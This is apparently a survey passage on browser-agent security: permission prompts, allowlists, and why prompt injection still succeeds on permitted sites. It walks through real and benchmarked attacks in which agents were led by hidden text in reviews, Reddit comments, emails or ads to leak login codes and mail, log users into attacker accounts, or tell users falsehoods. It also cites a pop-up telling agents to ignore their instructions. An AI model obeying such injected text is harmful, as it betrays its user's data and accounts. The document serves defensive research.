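Phones had the same problem before agents did. Older apps asked for all their permissions at installation, which works only if the developer knows then what the app will need. Smartphone makers have since largely switched to asking at the moment of use. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research finding that users still often granted too much or too little, because they misunderstood the request, the screen was misleading or they were tired of deciding. A study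 of voice assistants also found that people want control but dislike frequent prompts. Agents make this conflict worse because one task can require many decisions.

Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with tools such as a travel service or a bank. Participants could answer yes or no, either for that occasion only or permanently. In 5 of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

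No participant made the right choice every time, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the data. Sharing too much was much more common than sharing too little. When participants wrongly believed the data were necessary, they shared them in 78.2% of cases. Even when they recognised the data as unnecessary, they agreed to share them in more than a third of cases. They were more careful with obviously sensitive data such as social security numbers, and sometimes withheld them even when the task couldn't have worked without them.

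The study was about data, and its participants had nothing at stake, so its percentages don't apply directly to websites. But users deciding which websites to allow would probably face the same main difficulty. To judge a request for an unfamiliar host, they have to know whether the task needs it, and few people could tell a shop's payment provider from an attacker's server by name.

Wu and colleagues propose a model that learns from a user's earlier answers and those of similar users. It predicted participants' decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when limited to high-confidence predictions. Without any earlier answers from the user, accuracy was 66.9%. Such a model would reduce the number of prompts, but if the user tends to share too much, an accurate prediction would repeat that mistake without giving the user a chance to reconsider.

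The best evidence on how users become habituated to agents' permission prompts comes from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. Most of them probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

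The decline during the session is strong evidence of habituation, but the comparison with the automatic check calls for some caution. The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. Still, the gap is too large for these factors to explain easily. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

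Users reviewed plans much more critically and rejected 39% of them. Some of these rejections must have been about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but the figure suggests that people do read plans. A single question at the start, listing all the sites the agent expects to need, is therefore likely to get more attention than a separate prompt for each site. Later prompts would then be rare, and an unexpected site would stand out.

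### How current consumer agents grant access

Consumer products have been moving away from asking about each site. The table shows the usual settings of four agents.

| Agent | How it gets access to a website | What still needs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | An automatic check reviews each action | Opening financial sites, entering sensitive information, granting authorisations |
| Gemini in Chrome | The user approves a plan, and Gemini chooses the sites | Opening sensitive financial or health sites, first use of a stored password, completing a payment |
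| Dots | Built-in rules and the user's own rules determine when it asks | Each purchase through ChatGPT Wallet |
| Muse | It asks for some actions and takes others alone | Every purchase |

Claude in Chrome has two side panels that handle sites differently. In the classic panel's manual mode, Claude presents a plan naming the websites it wants to use and must ask again before using any other, although in an earlier test by Zenity Labs it opened Wikipedia without asking. The newer panel has no such plan. By default, Anthropic's software approves most actions automatically, while in manual mode the user can allow a single action or everything on that website. Max and Team customers already have the newer panel, and Anthropic is extending it to the Pro plan. Most individual users will therefore have no list of sites for a task unless they name the sites in their request, and even then the limit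 depends on the model following it.

Gemini in Chrome also presents a plan, but Google advises users to check whether Gemini has understood the request, the page and their personal information. Gemini chooses the sites and may share personal information with them. It needs the user's permission to use a stored password on each site, and users can withdraw that permission in the password manager.

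Dots work on a computer in OpenAI's cloud and have their own browser. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that users can write rules about which actions need approval. When a Dot looks for useful work unprompted, it can't control the browser and can use only tools that read from connected apps. For ChatGPT's cloud browser in general, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to approve access to a website if ChatGPT asks. A user who wants tighter control over Dots could write a rule requiring approval for every new site, but would then get the constant prompts that others complained about.

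Most permissions in Muse, Meta's personal agent, apply to connected apps and to actions. For example, a user can let it read email but not send any. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), a second agent, responsible for security, compares what Muse does and what data it shares with what the user has allowed. By default, Muse asks for approval before only some actions. Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* suggests changing this to "always ask" because the default relies on Meta's AI to recognise which actions are low-risk.

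Muse users can also choose how long a permission lasts, except for purchases, and they can easily choose wrong. Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked Muse to sell some items on Facebook Marketplace. Muse prepared a message that contained his home address, and Robb chose "allow always" instead of "allow one time". He expected Muse to check with him before sharing the address, but it sent the message to everyone who made an offer, according to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*. The security agent Meta describes would have had no grounds to block the message, since Robb had given permission. Approvals that end with the task, like the one-turn approvals in OpenAI's system for companies, limit such mistakes. But Robb's buyers were all part of the same task, so the prompt would also have had to state who would receive the address.

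## What an attacker can still do inside the permitted sites

An agent can't visit an attacker's site, or send data there, if its software refuses every site the job doesn't need. This is the strongest argument for a strict allowlist, and *Building Browser Agents* illustrates it with an agent that copies customer data from a company's customer database into Salesforce, a service for managing sales. If the network lets the agent reach only those two sites, an injected instruction to open a third one fails even if the model is completely fooled, because the block depends only on a comparison of host names.

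The argument shows that the agent stays on the permitted sites. For the agent to be safe there as well, either those sites must contain no hostile text, or hostile text must be unable to do damage because no attacker can read what the agent writes and every action available to the agent is harmless. *Building Browser Agents* accepts that attackers can hide commands in the changing content of trusted websites, and it adds a separate block on dangerous clicks. But an operator who uses only the allowlist depends on these assumptions, and each has clear counterexamples.

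### Hostile text on a permitted site

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie from a shop. An attacker has written a review telling the agent to reply with the user's card details. The shop has to be on the allowlist, and the agent has to read the reviews to do the task, so it will also read the attacker's text.

Web pages commonly include content that the site's owner doesn't control. Villa and Tan collected 5,664 saved pages, half from popular public sites and half from recorded web tasks, and used language models to label who controlled each part. They counted 90,408 elements from the sites' users, marketplace sellers or outside companies such as advertisers, an average of 16 per page. An attacker could have supplied any of this text, though very little of it is hostile.

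Private business systems are safer, but they also contain text from strangers. Customers write the emails and contact form messages in a customer database, so the agent in the Salesforce example may well read an attacker's message without leaving its two permitted sites.

### Places where an attacker can read what the agent writes

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a 2025 attack in which researchers at the browser maker Brave put instructions for Perplexity's browser Comet in a Reddit comment. The user only asked Comet to summarise the page, but Comet followed the instructions. It looked up the email address of the user's Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code and read the code in the user's Gmail. It then posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit, where the attacker could use them to take over the account.

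The attacker did not need to run a server. One step used an odd spelling of Perplexity's host name, which an allowlist that matches names exactly would have blocked, but an attacker could skip that step and have the agent post something else from the user's mail. An allowlist containing only Reddit would have kept the agent out of Gmail, but a list meant to cover a whole working day would probably include both sites.

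Perplexity released a first fix two days after the report, but it was incomplete. Brave's final test before publication suggested the problem was solved, but later testing showed that it was not.

Shared documents and forms can also receive stolen data. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a flaw in an email assistant whose content security policy blocked requests to unknown hosts but allowed docs.google.com. Google Forms uses the same host, and anyone can create a form there. A hostile email made the assistant write an image address that pointed to the attacker's form and included the contents of other emails. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted those contents as answers to the form. One reply from the assistant leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

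Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the next working day and then released patches. The assistant was not a browsing agent, but a navigation allowlist that includes docs.google.com has the same gap.

Google made a similar mistake with its chatbot Bard in 2023. It let Bard load images only from hosts under google.com, but users can run their own small programs at script.google.com, one of which could receive the data. Willison notes in *Hacking Google Bard* that the attack came from a shared Google document and that Google said it had fixed the problem.

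Some permitted sites leak data even though the attacker can't publish anything there. The security firm Trail of Bits tested several browsers with built-in agents, which it does not name because the makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes two such leaks:

- **A name that doesn't exist:** the agent tries to open a made-up subdomain of Wikipedia whose name contains the stolen data. The page doesn't load, but anyone who can observe the traffic can read the name in an unencrypted DNS query.
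- **A search:** the agent searches Google for the stolen data together with some very rare words. Google shows website owners which searches involved their pages, so an attacker can look for the rare words there.

Both methods are better suited to leaking a name or a login code than a whole mailbox. An allowlist that names exact hosts and is checked before the DNS query stops the made-up subdomain, but it can't stop the search if the agent needs Google.

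### Harmful actions on the right site

An attacker may want the agent to take a harmful action rather than leak data. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an advertisement on a shopping site that makes the agent buy something with the user's saved card. The agent is on the right site, and the user's own task may require the same purchase button. On a code-hosting site, similar text could make an agent delete a project instead of commenting on it.

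*Building Browser Agents* proposes that ordinary code check the label of each button before the agent clicks it. If the label contains a word such as "refund", "delete", "transfer" or "password", the user has to confirm the click. The model can't overrule this code. The check is also harder to evade than a word filter for scripts, because an honest website writes the labels and an attacker usually can't change them. But it misses a button labelled "remove" and probably most labels in other languages, and it interrupts an agent that is only deleting a search filter. A fixed rule also can't determine whether the user wanted a particular purchase. CELLMATE's policies avoid the problem with labels by naming the requests behind the buttons, but they depend on someone mapping each site.

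An attacker can also get an agent to log the user into the attacker's account on a permitted site. Some services log users in through a link sent by email. Trail of Bits put such a link, for its own account, on a hostile page. An agent asked to summarise the page opened the link and silently logged the user's browser into that account. An attacker could then have seen anything the user entered there. An allowlist that includes the service allows the link wherever the agent finds it, because the link leads to the genuine service.

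An attacker can use an agent to give its user false information without making the agent take any other action. Trail of Bits posted text on GitHub that led an agent to tell its user that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The same method could lead a shopper's agent to recommend a bad product, which the user might then buy themselves.

### How the allowlist still narrows the attack

With an allowlist, an attacker needs a place to write on one of the permitted sites and, to steal data, a way to read it there. Finding these takes some knowledge of what the agent does. Without an allowlist, the attacker can put the same text on thousands of pages and collect the results on one server. A permitted site's staff can also delete the text and close the attacker's account.

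An allowlist restricts an attacker much more if it is short and the sites on it are private. A customer who sends hostile text to the company in the Salesforce example might get the agent to corrupt some records. To steal records, the customer would need the agent to send a message or publish a page, and a company can often deny the agent's account these rights. An attacker has many more options if the list includes Gmail, Reddit and Google Docs.

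Published attacks give a rough idea of what an allowlist excludes. Villa and Tan's three main tests used a pop-up designed to send the agent to a malicious website. The pop-up worked against an unprotected agent in 64% to 100% of attempts. A navigation allowlist that also covered clicks would have blocked that website. Of the 56 attacks that Zverev and colleagues built, only 11 started on a website run by the attacker. Another 29 started in user content on a trusted site, and 16 in an embedded frame such as an advertisement. The researchers chose these proportions, so the figures don't measure how often each kind occurs in practice. Still, the 45 attacks that started on other people's sites show that it is easy to design attacks for an agent that visits only legitimate sites.

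### Four kinds of data path

A framework from Trail of Bits can help find the remaining gaps. It divides an agent's surroundings into four trust zones, between which data should move only under control: the agent's conversation and local memory, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits (each a separate zone), and the rest of the internet. It also names four classes of data path between the zones, which the last column of the table applies to a navigation allowlist.

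| Data path | What moves | Example | Effect of an allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text into the conversation | A hostile product review | Excludes other sites, but not strangers' text on permitted ones |
| CTX_IN (context in) | Private data from a website into the conversation | The agent reads the user's mail | Excludes private sites that aren't on the list |
| REV_CTX_IN (reverse context in) | Data from the conversation into the user's browser or accounts | A login to the attacker's account | None if the service is on the list |
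| CTX_OUT (context out) | Data from the conversation into outside requests | The agent opens an address that contains a login code | Blocks the attacker's server, but not a form or comment on a permitted site |

An injection alone can plant false information. With a path for sending data out, it can also leak the conversation, and if the agent can read private accounts too, it can leak their contents. Removing the injection, the path out or the account access prevents the theft of account contents, so an operator can check whether a proposed allowlist allows all three. A single site may provide all of them. Trail of Bits sent a hostile direct message on Instagram, and when the user asked for a summary, the agent collected names of contacts and parts of other messages. If the agent had a tool for using the page, it could then send them to the attacker through Instagram's chat.

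To stop an agent from leaking data to other sites, Trail of Bits proposes an extended same-origin policy. The software records the origin of every page the agent has loaded in a conversation. If the agent has loaded no pages, it may send requests anywhere. If all its pages came from one origin, it may contact only that origin. Once it has loaded pages from several origins, it may send no requests at all, because nobody can tell which page influenced the model.

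This approach would rule out most of the tasks people give to agents, though Trail of Bits describes it as flexible. An agent that had read a recipe could not open the grocer's site to buy the ingredients, and the Salesforce agent could not start its work. The rule also would not stop a leak inside Instagram, because that leak involves only one origin.

### SOPBench: carrying data from one permitted site to another

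An allowlist that contains two sites doesn't stop the agent from carrying private data from one to the other, and neither does the same-origin policy. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* measures this problem with SOPBench, a benchmark in which the "source" is the page the data come from and the "sink" is the page that receives them.

There are ten kinds of source, including email, banking, insurance and pharmacy pages. The five kinds of sink imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, all of which an operator might reasonably permit. Nearly all of the pages are synthetic, so the tests expose no real user's data. An attack runs as follows:

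1. The user asks the agent to do something ordinary on the source page that involves private data.
2. The data remain in the agent's history.
3. The user asks for another ordinary task on the sink page, such as replying to a comment.
4. Text on the sink page tells the agent to write down the private data from the earlier page.

The researchers count a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker asked for. They tested five agent systems with six models in total. The three open-source systems (VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS) ran 100 times for each of the 50 combinations of source and sink. Comet and ChatGPT Atlas, which needed manual work, ran three times for each combination. The table adds up the published results for three pairings of a commercial browser and a model, all with handwritten attacks.

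| Sink | Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Atlas, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 17 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Discord | 14 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| GitHub | 15 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Reddit | 18 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Google Forms | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| All | 92 of 150 (61%) | 100 of 150 (67%) | 99 of 150 (66%) |

Google Forms is the most dangerous sink, probably because the attacker owns the whole form and the user has asked the agent to fill it in. A request for a card number then looks much like part of the task. Depending on the source, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked the data to Google Forms in 81% to 100% of runs, but to Reddit in only 3% to 42%. When another model repeatedly rewrote the hostile text to make it more effective, the range for Reddit rose to between 31% and 73%.

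These rates are far higher than the 2.64% that Anthropic measured in September for Claude Fable 5.1 without safeguards. The tests use different attacks, and none of the six models in SOPBench is current, so newer agents would probably do better. The same attack would still have to succeed only once to publish a pharmacy record.

SOPBench also includes passive violations, which happen without an attacker. The sink page contains the source page in a frame, and the user asks BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box. BrowserOS copied data out of the frame every time, with all three models tested. This resembles the data theft in the University of Washington study, except that here the user requests the copying. The practical risk is lower than this result suggests, because many sites with private data forbid other sites to embed them. The agent committed no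 violations when it visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained hostile text.

### SOPGuard's labels and confirmations

SOPGuard, which comes from the same researchers, tracks where each piece of data originated. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, the software stores the text with the page's origin as a label.
2. When the model produces new text, such as a summary, the software asks the model which stored pieces it used. The new text inherits their labels.
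3. Before the agent writes into a page, the software compares the labels of the text with the page's origin.
4. If they differ, it pauses the action and shows the user both origins. The agent continues only if the user approves.

Labeling every new text with every site in the history would be simpler and would never miss a source, but it would raise false alarms throughout any long session. Asking the model to infer the labels is usually accurate. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3, the overlap between the inferred and correct labels was at least 0.955 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with data from ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

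SOPGuard reduced both passive and attacker-driven violations to zero on SOPBench. Besides the 2.07% to 5.79% slowdown mentioned earlier, the labelling adds to the cost of the model. The violation rate rose slightly when hostile text told the model to report the wrong source as well as leak the data, because the model that assigns the labels also reads the attacker's text.

The figure of zero violations shows that SOPGuard stops and asks, but it doesn't measure whether real users refuse, because a transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Users may pay more attention to a warning that their pharmacy data are about to go to Reddit, particularly if such warnings are rare.

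The available detectors aren't accurate enough to block hostile pages in advance. The researchers tested five on the sink pages. The best at finding hostile text missed at most 1% of it but also flagged 6% to 44% of the clean pages, depending on the site.

### When moving data is the task

For the Salesforce agent, every useful action moves data from one site to another. SOPGuard would interrupt the agent each time it filled in a field with customer data. With 200 customers and five fields each, the user could face 1,000 confirmations and would soon approve them without reading. One confirmation is reasonable in the researchers' example of a user who asks an agent to send a shipping address from a shop to a friend on Discord. For repeated work, the software could ask once for permission to move specific data in one direction between two named sites, and end that permission when the task is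 done.

Zverev and colleagues argue that the origin is the wrong thing to check, because many legitimate tasks cross origins and a leak from a private profile to a public comment can happen within a single site. Their system, SPIDES, relies on websites to label the parts of their pages. One label states whether the site vouches for the content, and the other lists which sites may read it. If the customer database listed Salesforce as a permitted reader, the agent could copy the records there without asking, but a hostile message could not make it copy them to Reddit.

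SPIDES replaces strangers' text and private data with placeholders in what the main model sees. A second model without tools can process the hidden text, for example to summarise a review, and its answer is also hidden from the main model. If the main model requests a stranger's text, the software treats all the model's later actions as possibly influenced by an attacker, and the user must approve every later click on any site where they may have an account. SPIDES always blocks script evaluation because nobody can determine a script's effects in advance.

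The test environment has 28 linked websites, 56 ordinary tasks and the 56 attacks mentioned earlier. Of the ordinary tasks, 22 require moving data between sites. For most attacks, the researchers assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls the model as soon as it reads the hostile text. The test therefore measures how well the limits around the model work, rather than how well the model itself resists attack.

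| | SOPGuard | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, depending on the model | 53.2% to 73.2% | 0% |
| Approvals per completed task | 0.22 | 1.84 |
| What it needs from websites | Nothing | Labels on page elements |

SOPGuard does badly here mainly because it was not designed to stop attacks within one site, or harmful actions that carry no data across sites. With SPIDES, the five models completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. Three of them completed about 5 to 11 percentage points fewer than without protection. The two Claude Opus models did better with SPIDES, one slightly and the other clearly, partly because it hid login details and phishing messages that would have led them to refuse some tasks.

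The results assume that the user recognises every hostile request, but real users don't. The labels are an even bigger obstacle, because a shop gains little from labelling its pages until many customers use such agents, although Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. The labels also identify sites, not people, so SPIDES can't always distinguish the user's friend from an attacker if both have accounts on the same messaging service.

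### Filtering inside a page

Operators can also restrict what an agent sees within a page without the website's help. *Building Browser Agents* suggests removing the message area from LinkedIn pages before a recruiting agent sees them. The agent then can't leak private messages from that area, even if an attacker misleads it, because they never reach the model. But someone has to write a rule for each site and update it when the site changes.

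Prismata tries to produce these rules automatically. Before each action, it decides which parts of the page the agent may see and which it may use:

1. A model reads only the user's task, without the page, and decides which kinds of content the task needs. Cancelling a subscription, for example, requires no reviews or advertisements.
2. For each button, link and field, a model decides whether the task requires it. It sees only the element and the page sections that enclose it, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision.
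3. A model works through the page from the outer sections inwards and labels who controls each part. Once it reaches a heading such as "Customer reviews", everything inside counts as user content. No inner part can receive more trust than the section around it.
4. Ordinary code removes the content the task doesn't need, makes the remaining strangers' text read-only, and refuses clicks on forbidden elements.

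The weak point is a button in a section that opens with the attacker's text rather than a heading or similar clue. Villa and Tan found 94 such cases among the 90,408 elements, and most were ordinary links.

They tested Prismata on WebArena with an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini. Without an attack, the agent completed 29.9% of the tasks, or 26.6% with Prismata switched on. The filter therefore cost about one in nine of the tasks that the agent could otherwise do. Under attack, Prismata helped with both safety and usefulness:

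| Pop-up attack | Success without Prismata | Success with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% |
| Pretends that the task is complete | 92.5% | 0% |
| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 85.5% | 0.7% |

With Prismata, the average share of tasks completed during an attack rose from 4.5% to 23.0%. These are strong results for an unrestricted agent, but they are weaker evidence of what Prismata adds to an allowlist, because the pop-ups led to an outside website that an allowlist could block. A more relevant test uses attacks from the WASP benchmark, including one that tries to change the user's account email address without leaving the site. Across two settings with 21 cases each, one attack succeeded without Prismata and none succeeded with it. One prevented attack is too little evidence to establish how well Prismata works inside a permitted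 site.

Prismata needs many extra model calls. On a set of 20 tasks, the cost rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even though the software reused earlier decisions about similar pages. The model calls took about two and a half times as long in total, although some of them can run at the same time. The current version filters only text, so an agent that works from screenshots would still see everything.

Prismata can keep the shopper's agent from replying to reviews, sending messages or changing the password, because buying a bow tie requires none of these. But it has to let the agent read the reviews and place the order, so a false review can still determine which bow tie the agent buys. Villa and Tan leave this problem to the shop's moderators.
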